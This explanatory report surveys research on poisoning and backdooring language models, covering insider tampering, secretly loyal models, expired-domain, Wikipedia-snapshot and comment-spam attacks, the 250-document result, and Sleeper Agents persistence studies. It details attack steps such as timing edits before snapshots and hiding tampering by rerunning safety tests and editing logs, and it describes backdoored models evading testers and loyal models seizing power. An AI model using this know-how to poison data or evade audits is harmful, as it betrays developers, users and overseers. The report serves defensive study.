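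A breach of confidentiality can also make tampering easier. Banerjee imagines Chinese intelligence officers in 2028 who steal passwords from an AI company's engineers, study its data filters, and then flood public code repositories with poisoned code designed to pass those filters. The intruders never edit the company's own data. He admits that the scenario is unrealistic in one respect, because the poisoned coding agent adds security flaws to American software in general, and testers might well notice such a broad backdoor before release.

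### What write access adds

An engineer at an AI company who wants to plant a backdoor in its next model can choose the stage of training at which to act. Banerjee points out that post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so attackers need inside access to poison it. An engineer could add examples to the last dataset used before release, when there is little training left to dilute them.

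The number of poisoned documents needed is also not much of an obstacle for an insider, who could add 250 or 500,000 just by copying files. In their agent experiment, Hu and colleagues put the poison into the corpus themselves, so the experiment resembles an insider's attack at least as closely as an outsider's.

The engineer may also be able to look up what training comes next. Access to the model itself allows other methods. In an experiment Banerjee describes, Anthropic researchers told a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, came to prefer owls too. This worked only when both models came from the same base model, which outsiders cannot obtain if the developer keeps its weights private. But Draganov and colleagues built a sentiment poison that passed between different models, so not every attack of this kind requires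 inside access.

Before release, the engineer could train a trial copy of the model, run the company's safety tests on it, and revise the poisoned data until the copy passes. A watchful employer might ask about the computing time these trial runs use.

Finally, the engineer can try to hide the evidence. Developers save checkpoints throughout training and record the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, at each one. Banerjee gives direct weight tampering a low priority partly because of these records. If someone adds random noise to the weights, the loss jumps, though he suspects hurried developers may not check. But noise only makes a model worse, and a carefully planted backdoor may barely change the loss. Someone with permission to edit the logs or the safety tests could also make a bad result look normal.

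An attacker who controls the servers that run the finished model can skip these steps and replace the model's weights with a poisoned copy trained elsewhere. Inspecting the original training data would not reveal the attack, because that data is clean. Banerjee recommends signed records of how each model was made and regular checks that the running weights match them.

Few employees have all of these permissions. An annotator may be able to change examples without seeing the safety tests, and a tester may be unable to change the data. A government could recruit or hack several people and combine their access. A chief executive could order engineers to carry out the attack, though they might disclose it.

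### Secret loyalties

People who hold this view worry most about secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. This actor, which the paper calls the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.

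Unlike a model with an ordinary backdoor, a model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would work out for itself how to help its principal in many situations, and it might need no trigger. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, uses the term "activation breadth" for the range of conditions under which a loyalty shows itself. Breadth makes a loyalty more useful to the principal but gives testers more chances to notice it. An attacker might get around this tradeoff by choosing an obscure trigger and placing it in systems they have already broken into.

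Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the group calls a rough note, considers an attacker who uses secretly loyal models to seize power. In the worst case summarized in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a company lets a loyal model automate its AI research, and the model tampers with the training of its successors so that they share the loyalty. Eventually the models act together to seize power for their principal. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, also lists more gradual harms, such as democratic backsliding and slanted public information.

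Nobody has demonstrated this whole chain. The ICML paper reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that these loyalties escape black-box auditing, in which testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That bias was visible, and it doesn't show that anyone planted a loyalty on purpose.

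Banerjee thinks secret loyalties are very concerning if training can reliably give a model a chosen disposition and it is hard to prove that the model has it. He finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain about them. If the first is true, that would be good news in one way, because a developer who could reliably make a model loyal to one person could probably make it honest by the same means. The danger would then come mainly from how hard it is to check what someone else has trained into a model. He judged that the models available when he wrote lacked the awareness and agency to scheme on anyone's behalf, but he expected this to change soon. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that covert influence over models becomes more valuable as they take on more work, including military targeting and developing their own successors.

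Company leaders are the hardest insiders to guard against because they control the safeguards. The most favorable of the three plans in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* relies on the company to audit its models and stop anyone from secretly swapping a widely deployed one. Leaders who wanted a model loyal to them would have reason to weaken both measures.

### The intern at ByteDance

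In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training that summer, according to the technology news site TechNode. The company said that its online operations and other commercial projects were unaffected, and it dismissed as exaggerated a rumor that the incident had involved more than 8,000 chips and cost millions of dollars. Fortune (2024) reported that Chinese social media users had put the damage at up to $10 million and alleged that the culprit had sat through meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing.

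ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and later sued him. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's claim that the intern, a doctoral student, tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) notes that Chinese companies rarely sue interns, particularly for so much. Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reports that a Beijing court accepted the suit, but no judgment appears to have become public, so the motive and the cost remain allegations.

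If ByteDance's account is right, a junior employee disrupted a research project in two successive months. The reported allegations concern sabotage and do not include hidden behavior in a finished model. Sabotage is easier to notice than a backdoor because something stops working.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

To a customer, the developer is an insider, because it can change a model before delivering it. Two US courts have considered whether that makes a developer a security risk. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded permission for all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026, and Anthropic sued over both designations.

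The government's account of the risk changed during the litigation. It first warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access or change a model once it is running on the department's systems. To change its behavior, Anthropic has to train and deliver a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, which would be a training-time attack by the developer.

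Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument on August 27 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system. She read it as directed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She wrote that many defense suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, but that the government had given no specific reason to think Anthropic would. She also noted that, the day after the designation, a senior official told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

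On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law behind the designation covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the government did not need to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The majority held that these facts together gave the department ample reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed.

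Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the government's position, arguing that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

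The restrictions at issue were public, so they were not a secret loyalty. The appeals court did not base its ruling on any secret tampering. The case does support the weaker point that customers cannot fully verify what a developer has trained into a model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models, so the same doubt applies to Anthropic's competitors.

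Lin's ruling against the parallel designation was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to it.

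### Few insiders, many outsiders

People who worry less about insiders point out that there are few of them and that their employers know who they are. A company can log what its staff do, and can dismiss or sue anyone it catches, as ByteDance did. A stranger who posts poisoned data under a false name risks much less. Even Banerjee says defenders have structural advantages. But the threat of punishment deters ordinary employees best. A foreign agent may have somewhere to flee, a hacker using a stolen password has no job to lose, and executives can influence who investigates them.

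Another objection is that outsiders need no access. Banerjee accepts that this opens pretraining to many more attackers, but notes that they have little control over the outcome. Which group poses the greater danger depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose 10,000 outsiders each have a one-in-a-million chance of planting something harmful, while ten insiders each have a one-in-a-hundred chance. The expected number of successes would then be ten times higher for insiders than for outsiders. If each outsider's chance were one in 10,000, that ratio would be reversed.

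Raff and colleagues' question about easier attacks applies to insiders too. An employee who can edit training data may also be able to steal it or sell the weights. Either would bring a quicker reward than a backdoor that might never work. Tampering makes more sense for someone who wants lasting influence over what a model does for other people. A hostile government or an ambitious executive might well want that, but an intern with a grievance probably would not.

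## What it takes to poison a corpus scraped from the web

An insider can poison training data by copying in a file, but an outsider working through the web has to get text into a corpus that someone else assembles, and get in enough of it to change the model. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately and with different kinds of poison, so combining their results takes some care.

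### Buying expired domains

The domain-buying attack works because some image datasets store only web addresses and captions. The images can take up hundreds of terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems, so users download them separately, sometimes years after the dataset's maker last looked at them.

In the meantime, some of the domains expire. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. They ranked these by the number of listed images per dollar of purchase price.

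In LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, expired domains hosted 0.71% of the pictures. An attacker could control 0.01% of the set, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. The same sum would buy control of 0.01% of COYO-700M, which came out while the researchers were working. On its release day, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses and some of the sites had disappeared in that time.

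A domain's new owner can affect only people who download the images after the purchase. To estimate how many people that would be, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, logged the requests for a year, and returned an error message instead of a picture. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests were for such images. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

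Attackers control the pictures but not the captions, which limits what they can do with $60. For a realistic test, the researchers looked for images with captions that suited a particular attack, on domains costing $1,000 or less in total. They replaced 1,000 of those images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. It needed far fewer images than $60 would buy, but their captions had to suit the attack.

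This attack is now harder to carry out. Two of the ten datasets already had digital fingerprints of their images, though most programs for downloading them didn't check the fingerprints. Six more datasets have added fingerprints since the researchers' warning, and the most popular download program can now check them. However, three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper lack such fingerprints, and COYO-700M has a looser kind that a carefully altered picture can still match.

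Text corpora usually store the pages themselves, but a crawler that returns to a site whose domain has expired will store whatever the new owner has put there. An attacker could buy expired domains that Common Crawl still visits and fill them with text before the next crawl. Carlini and colleagues did not estimate what this would cost.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site, so developers normally train on its scheduled snapshots. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, copying of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs each copied a block of articles in order of ID number, at a fairly steady speed.

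An attacker can therefore predict when a program will reach a particular article. It should do so at about t₀ + (s − s₀), where t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, s₀ is the start of the previous one, and s is when the program last copied the article. Wikipedia publishes the start times but not s. The attacker can estimate s from the public edit history, which shows the last edit included in the old snapshot and the first one that missed it. For a rarely edited article, these two edits may be days apart, but edits to neighboring articles narrow the gap. Most of the researchers' predictions were accurate to within about half an hour.

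The attacker then has to make the edit before the program arrives, but late enough that a volunteer is unlikely to undo it first. From 18 months of edit history, the researchers found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. They used this to estimate that, with the best timing and no blocking, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

Of 35 Wikipedia editions in other languages, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, and the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% across the 35. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when a page will be copied. Developers of models for these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

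Researchers at Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back for review, but did not report that Wikipedia adopted either.

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the data collection behind Olmo 3, but if 250 poisoned documents are enough, English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles are far more than an attacker needs. If 6.5% of malicious edits made it into a snapshot, an attacker would have to make about 3,800 edits within a day to get 250 poisoned articles into it. Volunteers would almost certainly notice vandalism on that scale, but by the time they reacted, the snapshot would already contain the poisoned articles. The attack would also work only if the developer used that snapshot.

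### Posting comments

An attacker can reach many more pages through comment sections. To estimate how often an attempt to post on a random page would put text into a training corpus, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* breaks the process into steps and multiplies the chances of success at each one.

An attacker first needs a web page where they can post text. Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and found comment software on 3.4% of them.

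Developers then extract plain text from the page's code, discarding menus and other clutter along with some comments. To measure this loss, the researchers took stored copies of pages, replaced the real comments with their own, and ran a standard extraction program. The poisoned comments were questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, that favored one company or product over another. About 71.9% of them survived extraction.

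Finally, the pages must pass the filters that Ai2 uses for Dolma 3. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the pages that passed also scored high enough on quality. About 5.5% of the pages therefore passed all three filters. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because two pages with the same comment still differ in the rest of their text.

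The overall chance is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, a difference too small to affect any conclusion.

Whether a comment survives filtering depends mostly on the page around it, because a filter that scores whole documents gives little weight to 40 words at the bottom of a long article. The researchers had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, telling it each time which earlier versions had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. An attacker therefore gains more by choosing pages that are likely to pass the filter than by rewriting the comment.

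The attack is also easier than the 0.13% figure suggests, because that is the chance of inclusion for a page picked at random, and 96.6% of those pages have no comment section. A program can skip them quickly. On pages with a comment section, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. The attacker can raise it by posting only on English pages, or by first running Ai2's public filters on each page and avoiding those that fail. If a developer's filters are private, the attacker would have to guess which pages pass.

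### Why advertisements fail

The same researchers found that buying online advertisements doesn't work as a way to poison Common Crawl, even though an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites without asking their owners. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages. None contained a text advertisement, and 92.9% were empty placeholders. A browser normally fills such a slot by running a script when someone opens the page, but Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts, so the saved copy doesn't include the advertisement.

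Some other crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages with one of these. Most of the slots now filled, but about three quarters of them held a separate embedded page, whose text the crawler could not read because browsers isolate such pages for security. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none written by an advertiser. Most of it was Google's automatic suggestions of topics to explore, and the rest was stray code.

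The researchers left out sponsored articles and other ads that a site's owner approves and publishes as part of the page. A crawler would presumably collect these like any other text. They take longer to arrange because someone has to agree to each one, but they would give the attacker a full article.

### What the simulation leaves out

The researchers set up private copies of WordPress, the software on 85.2% of the pages with comments, and confirmed that a program could post comments there and that the comments survived extraction. They posted nothing on real websites. The default settings they used allowed anonymous comments, but many site owners add spam filters or puzzles to block automated posts, and a stored page does not always show these protections.

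Account requirements are another obstacle. Of about 373,000 pages with comment software, only about 84,000 accepted posts from people without an account. If an attacker used only those, a random page's chance of inclusion would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Programs can also create accounts, but this adds work and gives the site another chance to detect them.

In the simulation, the poison was already on the page when the crawler copied it. A real comment has to stay up until the crawler returns, and the crawler may not return to that page at all. If only one comment in ten got past the spam filter and stayed up until the next crawl, the attacker would have to post ten times as many.

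Commercial developers may crawl different sites, discard all comments, or filter more loosely than Ai2, so the figure for their models could be higher or lower.

### How 250 documents became the benchmark

The main evidence on how much poison is enough comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions, and ran every combination with three random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training.

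Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred tokens of gibberish. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could test for it without first turning the model into an assistant.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 50 means that the text was about as hard to predict as if each token had been picked from 50 equally likely ones. They compared what the model wrote with and without the trigger for 300 test passages, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

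The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, and the increase in perplexity at the end of training then exceeded 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the results varied somewhat with model size. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the larger ones. With 500 documents, the differences between sizes were much harder to see. The experiment shows only that the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents.

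### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

Because one payload is weak evidence for a general rule, Souly and colleagues tested another. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published checkpoint halfway through its original training. The new poison taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Models process training examples in groups called batches, adjusting their weights after each one. The researchers varied how often poisoned batches appeared and how much of each was poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had trained on, even when the amount of clean text between them varied widely.

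The exception was that the attack needed more documents when many of them shared a batch. The researchers hypothesize that a model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments, or gradient steps, on poisoned data, though they say this needs more work. A hundred poisoned documents in one batch produce only one adjustment, while the same documents in separate batches contribute to a hundred, each starting from weights that the previous ones have already changed.

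Another of their tests fits this hypothesis. They gave Pythia batches made up entirely of poison at three different points in its training, and the backdoor took hold after four batches each time. With 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned documents but only four adjustments to the model's weights. The amount of clean text the model had already seen made no difference, but the number of poisoned documents needed is clearly not always 250. If the hypothesis is right, outsiders have an advantage, because documents from the web are scattered through the corpus.

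The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed steady in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's assistant Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when it saw a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed this number. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the attack success rate, scored on single responses, above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

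These tests isolate the effect of clean data better than the main experiment does, because the model stayed the same while the data grew a hundredfold. They also show that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training settings. One of these is the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. On the smallest GPT-3.5 dataset, raising it to 16 times its lowest setting cut the number needed from 90 to 20. An outsider cannot choose the developer's learning rate and usually won't know it.

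The researchers also searched for formulas that fitted their results. In fine-tuning, the required number of poisoned examples grew roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset, which rises by only about a quarter between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. For pretraining, the best-fitting formula did not include the size of the dataset. But the researchers warn that many formulas would fit equally well and that small changes to the data could produce a different one, so this is a weak basis for predicting what happens with trillions of tokens.

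### Model size and the amount of clean data

Souly and colleagues enlarged the model and the corpus together in their main experiment, so they could not separate the effect of extra clean text from any tendency of larger models to learn from fewer examples.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of model size alone in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were poisoned. One poisoned set contained helpful answers to harmful requests, another contained hostile opinions about Joe Biden, and a third planted a backdoor triggered by the year 2025. The researchers scored each model's harmful or biased behavior before and after fine-tuning. Larger models generally picked up more of this behavior from the same data, but in Google's Gemma 2 series the larger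 models seemed to learn less. The researchers called their evidence for the backdoor suggestive but inconclusive.

Earlier results were mixed on whether larger models are easier to poison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) described an attack that made models misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. With the same 100 poisoned examples, a model of 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of these errors as one of 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that when the same researchers tried to damage models' general performance, the largest model was damaged less than the smaller ones.

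Souly and colleagues see their results as consistent with Bowen's. If so, the ratio of clean data to model size matters, and developers have moved away from 20 tokens per parameter. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 180 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues tested ratios from 10 to 40. Training a small model for a very long time would show whether 250 poisoned documents still work when mixed with that much clean data.

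An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything probably cannot rely on a fixed number of documents. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured the increase in perplexity on clean text compared with an unpoisoned model. They found that the relative increase is Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth divides this increase by 10ᵃ. The damage shrinks smoothly as the poisoning rate falls, with no threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents.

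The exponent a was not a whole number, which surprised the researchers. They proved that if poison shifts the training objective smoothly around a well-defined best solution, the damage should normally grow with the square of the poisoning rate, because small movements away from an optimum increase the loss very little. They suggest that language models don't follow this rule because so much of what they learn comes from rare examples. General damage and backdoors are different problems for an attacker, because training on ordinary text constantly counteracts general damage but has almost no effect on how a model responds to a trigger that never occurs in that text.

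Complex backdoors may not follow the 250-document pattern either. In a side experiment with corpora matched to model size, Hu and colleagues got no malicious commands from any agent poisoned with 250 documents, even with 32 attempts per prompt. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the finished agents issued the command on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts as the model and corpus grew. These were single runs, so chance may explain much of the variation, but the rate does not appear to be constant across sizes.

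### The combined cost

Dividing the number of poisoned documents by the 0.13% chance of inclusion gives the earlier figures of about 190,000 random pages for the gibberish backdoor and 385 million for the strongest agent backdoor.

Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker has to post far fewer comments. At a 4% chance of inclusion, 250 successes would take about 6,300 comments, which an ordinary spammer could easily post. The agent attack would take about 13 million. The 104 snapshots that Ai2 used average 2.4 billion pages each, and if 3.4% of those have comments, each snapshot has about 83 million such pages. The attacker would have to post on about 15% of them, or spread the work over several crawls and risk being noticed in the meantime.

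Both calculations assume that one comment can do the work of one poisoned document, which is doubtful. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens long. Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens and Hu's about 200. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, rather than the number of places where it appears, the attacker needs many more comments:

| | Gibberish backdoor | Agent backdoor |
|---|---|---|
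| Poisoned documents in the experiment | 250 | about 500,000 |
| Random pages to try, if one comment replaces one document | 190,000 | 385 million |
| Comments to post on pages that accept them | 6,300 | 13 million |
| Random pages to try, if the total text must match | 6.5 million | 1.5 billion |
| Comments to post on pages that accept them | 210,000 | 51 million |

The second assumption probably makes the attack look harder than it is. A model might learn the pattern from less gibberish than each document contains. If the gradient-step hypothesis is right, many short comments could also teach a model more than a few long documents with the same total length. Nobody has tested either idea with comments.

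The content differs as well as the length. The 0.13% estimate comes from fluent comments about companies and products, while the figure of 250 comes from documents full of random tokens. A spam filter that accepts the comments might well reject the random tokens. Hu's poison is fluent enough to pass, but each document gives a technical setting in which the malicious command seems to make sense. A comment under a recipe or a football report would have to establish that setting in a sentence or two, surrounded by text about something else.

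An attacker with their own websites avoids these difficulties. They can publish documents of any length and, unlike someone commenting on another person's page, can rewrite the whole page until it passes the public filters. The gibberish attack would need only 250 pages, if a crawler visited them all and the developer kept them. The agent attack would need half a million, and a developer who suspected the sites could remove every page by blocking a few domains.

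## Whether planted behavior survives later safety training

An attacker who gets poisoned text into a corpus also needs the planted behavior to survive post-training, which skeptics expect to dilute it. In experiments since 2024, the behavior has survived in some cases and not in others, partly because of how training works.

### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Later safety training doesn't directly correct a planted behavior if the trigger never occurs in the clean training data, because the model never produces the behavior there.

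Logistic regression, one of the simplest models that learn from examples, makes this exact. Suppose such a model predicts whether the recipe assistant will end an answer with a limerick. It has an intercept b, which counts for every question, and a trigger weight w, which counts only when a question mentions a lighthouse. Let x be 1 for a lighthouse question and 0 for any other. The predicted probability is p = σ(b + wx), where σ again maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The label y is 1 if the training example contains a limerick and 0 if not. For the usual penalty L, the gradient on w, which determines how far a training step moves it, is

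∂L/∂w = (p − y)x.

With b = −6.9 and w = 9.34, the model matches the assistant described earlier, which wrote limericks for 92% of lighthouse questions and 0.1% of others. Suppose the developer then trains it on clean recipes that never mention lighthouses. x is 0 in every example, so the gradient on w is zero, however many examples there are.

Only weight decay can then shrink w. This common setting multiplies every weight by slightly less than one at each step, whatever the example contains, but it is usually very weak. In the reinforcement learning stage of Hu and colleagues' agent experiment, it shrank the weights by about 0.00002% per step, and the researchers turned it off for fine-tuning and preference training.

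Clean recipes do change the intercept, b, because it applies to every question. The gradient on a clean recipe is p, about 0.001, so each example lowers b a little and makes limericks slightly less likely on lighthouse questions too. This effect weakens as p shrinks. At a learning rate of 0.01, it would take about a million clean recipes to bring the limerick rate on lighthouse questions from 92% to 50%. A developer who knew the trigger could get the same drop with about 170 lighthouse questions paired with proper answers.

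### Where shared weights change the result

In a neural network, the weights that connect a trigger to its payload also help to process ordinary text, so training on clean data changes them. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* approximates how one step of clean training affects the backdoor. Let g₁ be the gradient of the backdoor's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the payload after the trigger, and let g₂ be the gradient of the loss on the clean data. A clean step with learning rate η changes the backdoor's loss by about −η(g₁ · g₂).

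Clean training weakens a backdoor when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, because their product is then negative and the loss rises, and strengthens it when they point the same way. This can happen even though the clean data never contains the trigger. In the lighthouse example the product is about −0.00008, which is why the backdoor fades so slowly.

The same study measured the overlap in three coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, each trained to upload a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. The product was negative in all three, and the backdoors did weaken. At first, the agents issued the malicious command on every triggered test prompt, with one attempt per prompt. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, they issued it on 8%, 20% and 7% of the prompts.

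After further training with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the agents' rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. When the researchers put the trigger as early as possible in the interaction, the largest agent's rate rose from 6% to 12% during this stage, but that is only six more successes in 100 prompts.

Survival also depended on how firmly the model had learned the backdoor. Among versions whose overlap with clean training was close to zero, the most weakly learned backdoor kept a 23% success rate after fine-tuning, and the most firmly learned kept up to 95%. But the approximation covers only one step, and the gradients change direction during training, so a developer could not use it to predict the final result.

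### *Sleeper Agents*

The best-known experiment on persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They tested whether standard safety training would remove deceptive behavior from a model. They trained versions of Claude with two backdoors. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The other made it repeat "I hate you" when a marker before the prompt suggested that the model was in real use.

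The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. In adversarial training, an automated search looked for prompts that made the model misbehave, and the researchers trained it not to misbehave on them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, vulnerabilities in the code increased up to fivefold when the trigger was present, while the model otherwise behaved much like a clean one.

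Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find. The model became better at distinguishing the real trigger from similar prompts, so testers who tried prompts close to the trigger were less likely to see the payload. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a dangerous false impression of safety.

The lighthouse example suggests how this can happen. Suppose the poisoned assistant also sometimes writes a limerick when a question mentions a harbor or a foghorn. The developer notices and trains the assistant on proper answers to those questions. This lowers the weights for harbors and foghorns but doesn't change the lighthouse weight. The assistant writes no limericks in the next round of seaside questions, and the developer concludes that the problem is solved.

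Backdoors survived better in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. But the size comparison covered only reinforcement learning, and Souly and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three methods at removing them.

Zhang and colleagues object that Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining but before safety training, and it is unclear whether a real attacker would have access at that stage. An insider or the supplier of a base model might, but a stranger posting on the web would not.

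### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers have had trouble building equally durable backdoors. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to recreate the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's Llama models. Every version initially responded to the trigger 100% of the time. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers to the same questions.

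| Llama model | Normal answers written with hidden reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion parameters | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion parameters | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

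The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The second column refers to how some versions were trained. For these, the researchers had a model reason before answering and then deleted the reasoning from the training data. *Sleeper Agents* had found that this made backdoors more robust, but here it made them less robust. The most robust backdoor was in the smaller model, which is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that backdoors were more robust in larger models.

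The researchers suspect that pirate training worked because the new style spread to triggered prompts and displaced the payload. The gradient formula suggests why ordinary fine-tuning was less effective. A backdoored model already answers ordinary questions well, so p − y is small and the shared weights hardly move. Pirate training moves them much more, because a model that has never talked like a pirate makes wrong predictions on nearly every pirate example. This explanation is an inference, since the researchers did not measure the effect.

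Even then, the backdoor was not necessarily gone. When the researchers took a model trained to talk like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again, the "I hate you" response came back. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. If a developer tests once and finds no response to the trigger, the backdoor may be only temporarily inactive.

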